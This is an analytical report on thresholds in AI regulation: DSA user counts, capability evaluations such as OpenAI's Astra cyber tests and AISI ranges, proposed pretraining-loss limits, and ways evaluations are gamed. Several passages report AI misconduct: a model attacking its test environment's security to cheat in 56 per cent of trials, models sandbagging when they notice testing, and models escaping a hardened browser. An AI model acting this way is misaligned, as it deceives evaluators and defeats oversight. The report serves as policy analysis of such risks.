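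Pinsent Masons reported that Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, had complained of unequal treatment because the Commission had designated Zalando based on visitor numbers and other companies based on user numbers. The General Court rejected the equal treatment argument. According to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on six grounds, including claims that the General Court had wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The appeal was still pending in October 2026.

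The ruling discourages one kind of gaming, because a company gains nothing by failing to keep records that would separate its users. But it rewards companies that can produce a separate count. Zalando now publishes two figures, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If the Commission or a court accepted the second figure, Zalando would be well below the threshold.

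### The fees charged to Meta and TikTok

The annual fee depends on the number of users, so the Commission needs comparable figures for each service. For the 2023 fees, it applied a common method to data from outside firms instead of using the companies' own counts. The General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) identifies these firms as Sensor Tower and Similarweb, which estimate the use of apps and websites.

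Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions because of a procedural error, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Because the counting method was essential to the fee, the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of regulation that Parliament and the member states can block, instead of attaching it to individual decisions. The court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay and left the fees in place for up to 12 months after its judgments become final.

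The Commission appealed both rulings in November 2025. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven fee cases, including these two, as still open in March. The cases involve Google, Amazon, Zalando, Stripchat, Meta and TikTok. Fees charged in 2025 totalled only €54.8 million, so the companies may care more about the method than the amount.

The cases don't directly affect anyone's designation, but Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, points out that the lack of a clear counting method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross 45 million users. Facebook, with 259 million users, would be in the strict tier under any reasonable method, but the choice of method may decide whether a service like Telegram is. If the Commission loses its appeals and has to write a detailed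 method into law, it would have a common standard for checking companies' own figures.

### ChatGPT's search function

OpenAI publishes a DSA user count for ChatGPT search, the part of ChatGPT that searches the web. The figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026), and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

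| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI's figure for March 2025 was almost the same as Telegram's 41 million a year earlier. OpenAI's next figure was nearly three times as high, so the company was evidently not keeping its count low. A six-month average also lags behind the current number of users when a service is growing fast. If monthly users rise in equal steps from 20 million to 60 million, the published average is 40 million, although the service has already passed the threshold.

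On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on a declared count of 159.1 million users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That is about 15 months after the end of the first period in which the published average was above 45 million users.

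Most of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine, which a user count couldn't settle. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that language models could fall under the DSA but needed analysis "case-by-case" (GDN Online). The DSA, passed just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT didn't fit that definition until it gained web access. Tying the threshold to population doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because the technology changed what there was to count.

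Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging. They also argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, even though the user count excludes people who only chat.

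If the narrow reading is right, the strict tier depends on the function that is easiest to count and leaves out one that may do more harm. Someone who discusses suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for hours might never trigger a web search. OpenAI also has some influence over its own count, because it decides when the model searches the web and when it answers from what it learned in training. But with 185.6 million search users, no plausible design change would bring the count below 45 million.

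The count also applies to a service rather than to the model behind it. If a bank builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the bank's customers do not count as users of ChatGPT search. A developer that sold only to other businesses could reach most of the EU population without having a DSA user count of its own.

### The 10,000 business users in the AI Act

The AI Act partly covers this kind of indirect reach. Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission to consider when it uses its wider power to designate a model as a systemic risk. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern reach. The first is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The second is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered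 business users established in the EU.

Reaching 10,000 users establishes only that a model has a large reach. The Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the strict tier, whereas crossing the compute threshold normally puts it there automatically. Staying at 9,900 doesn't guarantee that a model avoids the tier, because the Commission can still consider its reach along with other factors. Companies therefore have less reason to game the user count than to game a fixed cut-off.

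The number of registered business users is also a loose measure of exposure. A bank with 20 million customers and a freelance translator each count as one business user. The wording refers to businesses that have the model available to them, so an account that nobody has opened for a year might still count. Because the criterion depends on registration, it may miss companies that download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, without registering with the developer. A developer that sells through a cloud provider may not know how many businesses use its model, and could argue that those businesses are registered with the cloud provider instead.

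### User thresholds in China and California

Narrower duties have lower thresholds. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with people. The draft would require a provider to carry out a security assessment once its service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly threshold is less than 0.01 per cent of China's population, while the DSA's threshold is about 10 per cent of the EU's.

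Using two measures, monthly active users and registered accounts, makes this trigger harder to avoid. A provider could reduce its monthly active users by closing the service to newcomers for a while, but that would not reduce its registered accounts. However, registered accounts are a poor guide to current exposure, because many people try a chatbot once and never return. A provider could also avoid the trigger by splitting its users among several apps with different characters, unless the authorities treated them as one service.

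California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI system has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. They must offer a free tool for detecting content their system made, and embed hidden markers in its images, video and audio. The threshold isn't limited to users in California, so a system can reach it with few users there. Unlike the DSA, SB 942 doesn't require companies to publish their user numbers, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a small image generator is exempt.

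Popularity is a sensible criterion for the duty to mark AI-generated images, because fake images spread further when more people can make them. But the rule leaves out a tool with a few thousand users who specialise in deception. California set no minimum number of users for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Its SB 243 requires every operator to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. This fits the harm better, since an unpopular app can endanger a vulnerable teenager as much as a popular one.

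### How well user numbers track danger

User numbers are most informative about harms that occur one person at a time. If a chatbot harms one user in a million each month by giving dangerously wrong medical advice, a service with 185.6 million users harms about 186 people a month and a service with 1 million harms one. Two services with the same number of users can still differ greatly in how often they cause harm, which a user count doesn't measure.

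The General Court accepted a similar argument about scale in the Zalando case, emphasising that a marketplace with at least 45 million users can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. It also dismissed Amazon's challenge in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), a ruling both sides have appealed. These rulings establish that lawmakers may use size as a criterion, but not that size is a good guide to risk.

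The DSA can cover harms such as fake nude images, which a compute threshold covers only if the model involved happens to exceed it. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over manipulated sexually explicit images linked to Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. The Commission could act under the DSA because X, with 115 million EU users, was already in the strict tier. A separate app with the same image generator but only 2 million users would not have been in that tier.

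User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of harms that a single user can cause. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model to build a biological weapon. A service with 5 million users would then have a 99 per cent chance of having at least one such user, and growing to 45 million would barely raise that chance. A model with only a few hundred users could be just as dangerous if one of them is a skilled attacker.

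User counts don't work for two kinds of model. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, like one of the two in the Hugging Face intrusion, has no public users. And once a developer has published a model's parameters, people can run copies on their own computers without the developer knowing. Download figures don't solve this, because a single download may serve a million people through an app or never be used. Lowering the threshold would not close either of these gaps in coverage.

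## Capability evaluations as a trigger

A capability evaluation tests the model itself, rather than its market, as revenue and user numbers do, or how the developer made it, as training compute does. It can therefore cover a model that has no customers yet, or a small specialised one that took little compute to train.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) rank three ways of estimating capability by cost and accuracy. Training compute is the cheapest and crudest, benchmarks are in the middle, and tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, are the most accurate and most expensive. Toh and Jain want these tests to carry the most weight in deciding which models get the strictest controls.

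So far, capability thresholds appear mostly in companies' own policies. California's SB 53 gives them some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in roughly five steps. The company went through all of them in the summer of 2026 with a new model called Astra:

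1. Describe a threat. One is that attackers use a model to break into well-protected systems. Another is that the model attacks such systems without anyone asking it to.
2. Write a threshold, an ability that would make the threat realistic.
3. Choose tests that could reveal the ability.
4. Judge whether the results meet the threshold.
5. Apply the safeguards that the tier requires.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack.) A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

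OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

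On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened security before it was sure. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Acting on "cannot rule out" produces more false positives than waiting for proof, but a false negative at this level could be much worse.

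The safeguards included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's parameters, and automatic monitoring of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get around its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the risk low enough to release the model, giving a small group of testers first access to its most advanced cyber functions. Under this framework, a "Critical" rating delays a model's release and adds conditions but doesn't ban it.

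### Three ways to word a threshold

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies but describe dangerous capabilities differently. The table paraphrases one threshold from each company. Anthropic's is the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind's comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | The model reaches the threshold if | Evidence that would settle it |
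|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (cyber, Critical) | It can attack hardened systems by itself | Tests of the model alone |
| Anthropic (chemical and biological) | It can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon | A comparison of people with and without the model |
| Google DeepMind (cyber) | It helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | An estimate of how many attackers would use it and what damage they would do |

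Google DeepMind's wording is closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to test. No experiment can measure expected harm across the world, so the company has to combine test results with assumptions about attackers. OpenAI's wording is easier to test but less closely tied to harm, since a model could meet it even if no one misused the model.

Even OpenAI's threshold leaves room for argument, much of it over the word "hardened". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, concluded that attackers with the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts had watched Astra defeat a hardened browser. Both findings can be true if the targets differed. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, but a company that wanted a lower rating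 could have cited only Irregular's result.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber range

More outside evidence came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks for a model to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

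The table combines results from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) and, for the two older ranges, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
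| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The result is mainly relevant to the second condition, a complete attack from a broad goal. The models worked without human help against a hardened network, and they had to devise their own route because none had been planted. The result can't establish the first condition, which covers many real systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

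The test conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a capability test, because the tier is supposed to reflect what the model could do if they failed. The lack of a security team matters more, because it meant that Zero Energy did not test evading detection, the part of an attack in which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 per cent at evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was better than Sol at finding flaws and attacking networks.

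Still, it took only eight months to go from three successes in ten on a weak network to success in every completed run on a strong one. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". The range also gave little warning, because OpenAI's models went from no successes to a full score with no partial result in between. A company that had planned its security for the next model around GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would have been badly unprepared.

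A failure can also be less reassuring than it looks. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 28 per cent chance of failing 12 times in a row, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts with it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could afford to keep trying, though real defenders might notice after the first few attempts. Two models that always succeed also get the same score, even if one is much more dangerous, so the institute will need another range.

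### How well tests predict harm

A test on a cyber range is unusually similar to a real attack, because both consist of commands on a computer. Biology evaluations are less realistic, because a model may answer difficult questions about viruses, but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues measured this distance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference well within chance.

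The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, twice the five who finished in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

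The trial covered the leading models of mid-2025, and its result shouldn't be assumed to hold for those of late 2026. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Claude Fable 5.2 is about 30 points above o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and o3. The trial is better evidence about how to evaluate models than about today's risk. It suggests that strong results on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, and that evaluating a model against a threshold worded like Anthropic's requires experiments with people. The trial didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users.

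A capability test can also mispredict harm because it measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Yet Astra is in the higher tier, because the tier depends on ability. Tiering by ability is reasonable protection against misuse by people, but it is a poor way to rank how likely each model is to cause trouble unprompted. Toh and Jain would add a separate scale for autonomy, from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment.

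### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Dangerous-capability tests cover one danger at a time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, 2026) proposes shared limits on pretraining loss, which would be a more general trigger. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

For *n* tokens of text that the model hasn't seen, the loss is

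L = −(1/n) × Σ ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 per cent, its loss would be 0.69. *Perplexity* is another way of expressing the same quantity, and its logarithm is the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70.

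Loss has an advantage over training compute as a trigger because it reflects improvements in algorithms. It also keeps falling after models reach full marks on a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But a limit set on loss might not stay useful for long. Based on the rates that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's data, loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and less than five months at the pace since February 2026.

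*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Loss is difficult to compare between companies, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger, loss misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. On the second problem, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could therefore set a limit of 0.70 without knowing what it would prevent.

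Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test data. That may be harder than it sounds because, as Mowshowitz points out, companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the figure. Even two models from one company, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, split text differently.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises three objections. The first is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The table applies two hypothetical limits, one on loss and one on Anthropic's capability index, to the four OpenAI models compared earlier.

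| Model | Loss | Capability score | Would a loss limit of 0.89 stop it? | Would a score limit of 140 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss limit stops only GPT-4.5 and allows the two most capable models. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose loss hardly changed while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

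Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

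The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* made a related criticism of compute thresholds, warning that laws were relying on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to other methods.

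A limit would also leave companies free to keep improving their training methods while they waited. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports this as another of Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump if a company broke the limit or a competitor stole them. They still support the proposal because it would slow progress and developers could amend it later. But they want an independent adjudicator, and Pachocki's article doesn't name one.

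The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, since Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track loss together with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It is still unresolved what happens when these measures give conflicting results, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. If a company has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first, GPT-4.5's low loss would be a false positive, but o3 would no longer avoid the limits.

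### Composite capability indices

A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so unlike loss it reflects everything the model has learned by the end of training. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. An index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. The usual formula is

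expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160, the second model should score only 27 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, even though few models have taken every test.

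Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such an index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It ranks the four models in the table in the same order as Anthropic does, with GPT-4.5 at 137.2 and o3 at 146.8. Kaplan's example is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of Anthropic's scoring, though two indices that use similar benchmarks could share the same faults.

A capability index has a margin of error that a compute count doesn't. Epoch AI's plausible range for o3 is 143.9 to 148.9, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max it is 139.5 to 152.5. If the legal limit were 145, neither model would be clearly above or below it. A regulator could use the top of the range to be cautious, but that would penalise developers whose models have wide ranges because they have been tested less.

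As with IQ, the size of a ten-point step on the index depends on the statistical model, so going from 140 to 150 need not add as much risk as going from 150 to 160. The score is also an average over general tasks. A small AI model that only designs toxins would score very low, so an index can't replace tests for specific dangers.

### Late results, high costs and missing tests

Developers can't evaluate a model's capabilities until the model exists, so the strictest duties start after some of the risk has begun. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it had to pause internal work with the model wherever the stricter security requirements weren't yet met. That work had already been going on under weaker controls, though nobody reported any harm from it. A developer can reduce the delay by testing models during training and applying the stricter security whenever a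 model could plausibly reach the next threshold.

Good tests take a lot of work to make, even when running them takes little. The AI Security Institute built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, and two models completed the hardest one within the year. The biology trial needed laboratories, 153 volunteers and most of a summer. By the time the results appeared, the models it had tested were no longer the most advanced.

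Tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A company with no threshold for a harm may never look for that harm, and a model that passes every test can still be dangerous. A compute threshold is crude, but it applies to a large model even if no one has foreseen the danger.

Releasing a model's parameters also undermines the safeguards at the end of the sequence, which depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open model with less than $200 of compute. Other people can also retrain the model or connect it to new tools, which may give it abilities that the tested version lacked.

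Finally, the developer usually writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Toh and Jain acknowledge that self-assessment is fast, but they want independent bodies to certify the tiers because nobody outside verifies a developer's own rating. Outside evaluators can help only as far as the developer allows. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers could therefore check only part of METR's reasoning.

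## How capability evaluations are gamed or bent

A model can stay below a capability threshold for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The developer may test it in a way that doesn't bring out what it can do, or may rewrite the threshold or interpret it generously. The model may also notice that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. Companies have openly revised their policies, and models often suspect they are being tested, but no developer is publicly known to have been caught deliberately getting a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

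### How the set-up changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

A set-up is everything around the model during a test, such as the tools it can use, the notes it can keep and the time it has. If a law put every model that scored above 80 per cent in a strict tier, Astra would fall in that tier with one set-up but not the other.

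Both scores are valid. The score from the standard set-up is better for comparing models, because they all face the same conditions. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker can also adapt the software around a model.

Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a company's policy is to add safeguards once a model solves 20 of 40 difficult hacking tasks. Given only a short instruction, the model solves 12. With debugging tools and more time it solves 18, and after a week of extra training on similar tasks it solves 27. If the company stops testing before the extra training, it can truthfully report 18 and add no safeguards, even though somebody who steals the model's parameters can still do that training.

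Safety training can have the same effect. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse.

A regulator would want to know whether the last round of effort still raised a low score. In the example, tools and time let the system complete six more tasks, which suggests that more effort would add others. The low score would be more convincing if two further weeks of work had added nothing.

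Even evaluators with no reason to want a low score struggle to measure capabilities accurately. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Leaderboard tuning

The best-documented manipulation of AI test scores raised a score rather than lowering it. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, which determines the models' ranking. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. But Meta earned that score with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version ranked around 32nd when the Arena added it.

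Meta said it experiments with many custom variants and denied training on test questions. The Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their policies.

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the Arena. They found that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

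A company that tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score inflates its result, even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level.

The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public can't use. They did agree to change how the site selects models for comparison. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

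A company trying to stay below a danger threshold could use the same freedom in reverse:

| The developer's choice | To top a leaderboard | To stay below a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Adapt it to the model | Use a generic one |
| Version | Enter one tuned for the test | Test an early one, or one that often refuses |
| Several results | Publish the best | Publish a typical one |
| Time and tools | Allow plenty | Allow little |

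A developer could make every choice in the right-hand column without reporting a false number. But the two incentives limit each other, because a company that advertises its model as the best on the market at programming or helping hackers can't easily tell a regulator that the model is mediocre. A regulator could also compare the test conditions behind the advertised scores with those used in the safety tests. If the model had ten times as long to work in the marketing tests, the company would have to explain why.

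### Changing what a threshold requires

A company that writes its own policy can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put them in its "High" tier. In April it revised its Preparedness Framework, which now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

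OpenAI's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the policy makes one company's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor.

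Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the unilateral commitments to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had required a pause if the company's safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards in the old policy's higher tiers were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and that its tests often gave ambiguous results. For example, a model might know too much biology for the company to call it safe, but the tests might not prove that it was dangerous.

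These are serious reasons, and the ambiguity is real. The biology trial described in the previous section was also inconclusive, despite its 153 volunteers. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that pausing would put it at a disadvantage if others carried on. A commitment to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so a commitment it can withdraw at that point doesn't bind it to much.

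Neither change is gaming in the strict sense, because nobody altered a measurement or a report. The model still crosses the threshold, but crossing it has fewer consequences. California's SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its safety framework in this way if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in place of its old commitments, and outsiders sometimes review them. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 doing automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the case rested on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the model.

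### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A company can also keep its policy but dispute what it means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI stated in its safety documentation that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold and was treating it as High anyway. Two versions earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and predicted that models would reach the threshold soon.

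OpenAI applied several safeguards against misuse of the model, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released it without other safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI's framework required these for any model with high cyber risk. If so, OpenAI may have broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework.

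OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It told Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Fortune reported that, on OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal alone over a long period.

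OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. But the company published the clarification together with the model it affected, so even if OpenAI had always meant this, nobody outside could have relied on it beforehand. The allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI knowingly avoided a duty, though it does expose a weakness in SB 53. The law makes a company follow its own rules, and the company is the first to interpret them. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

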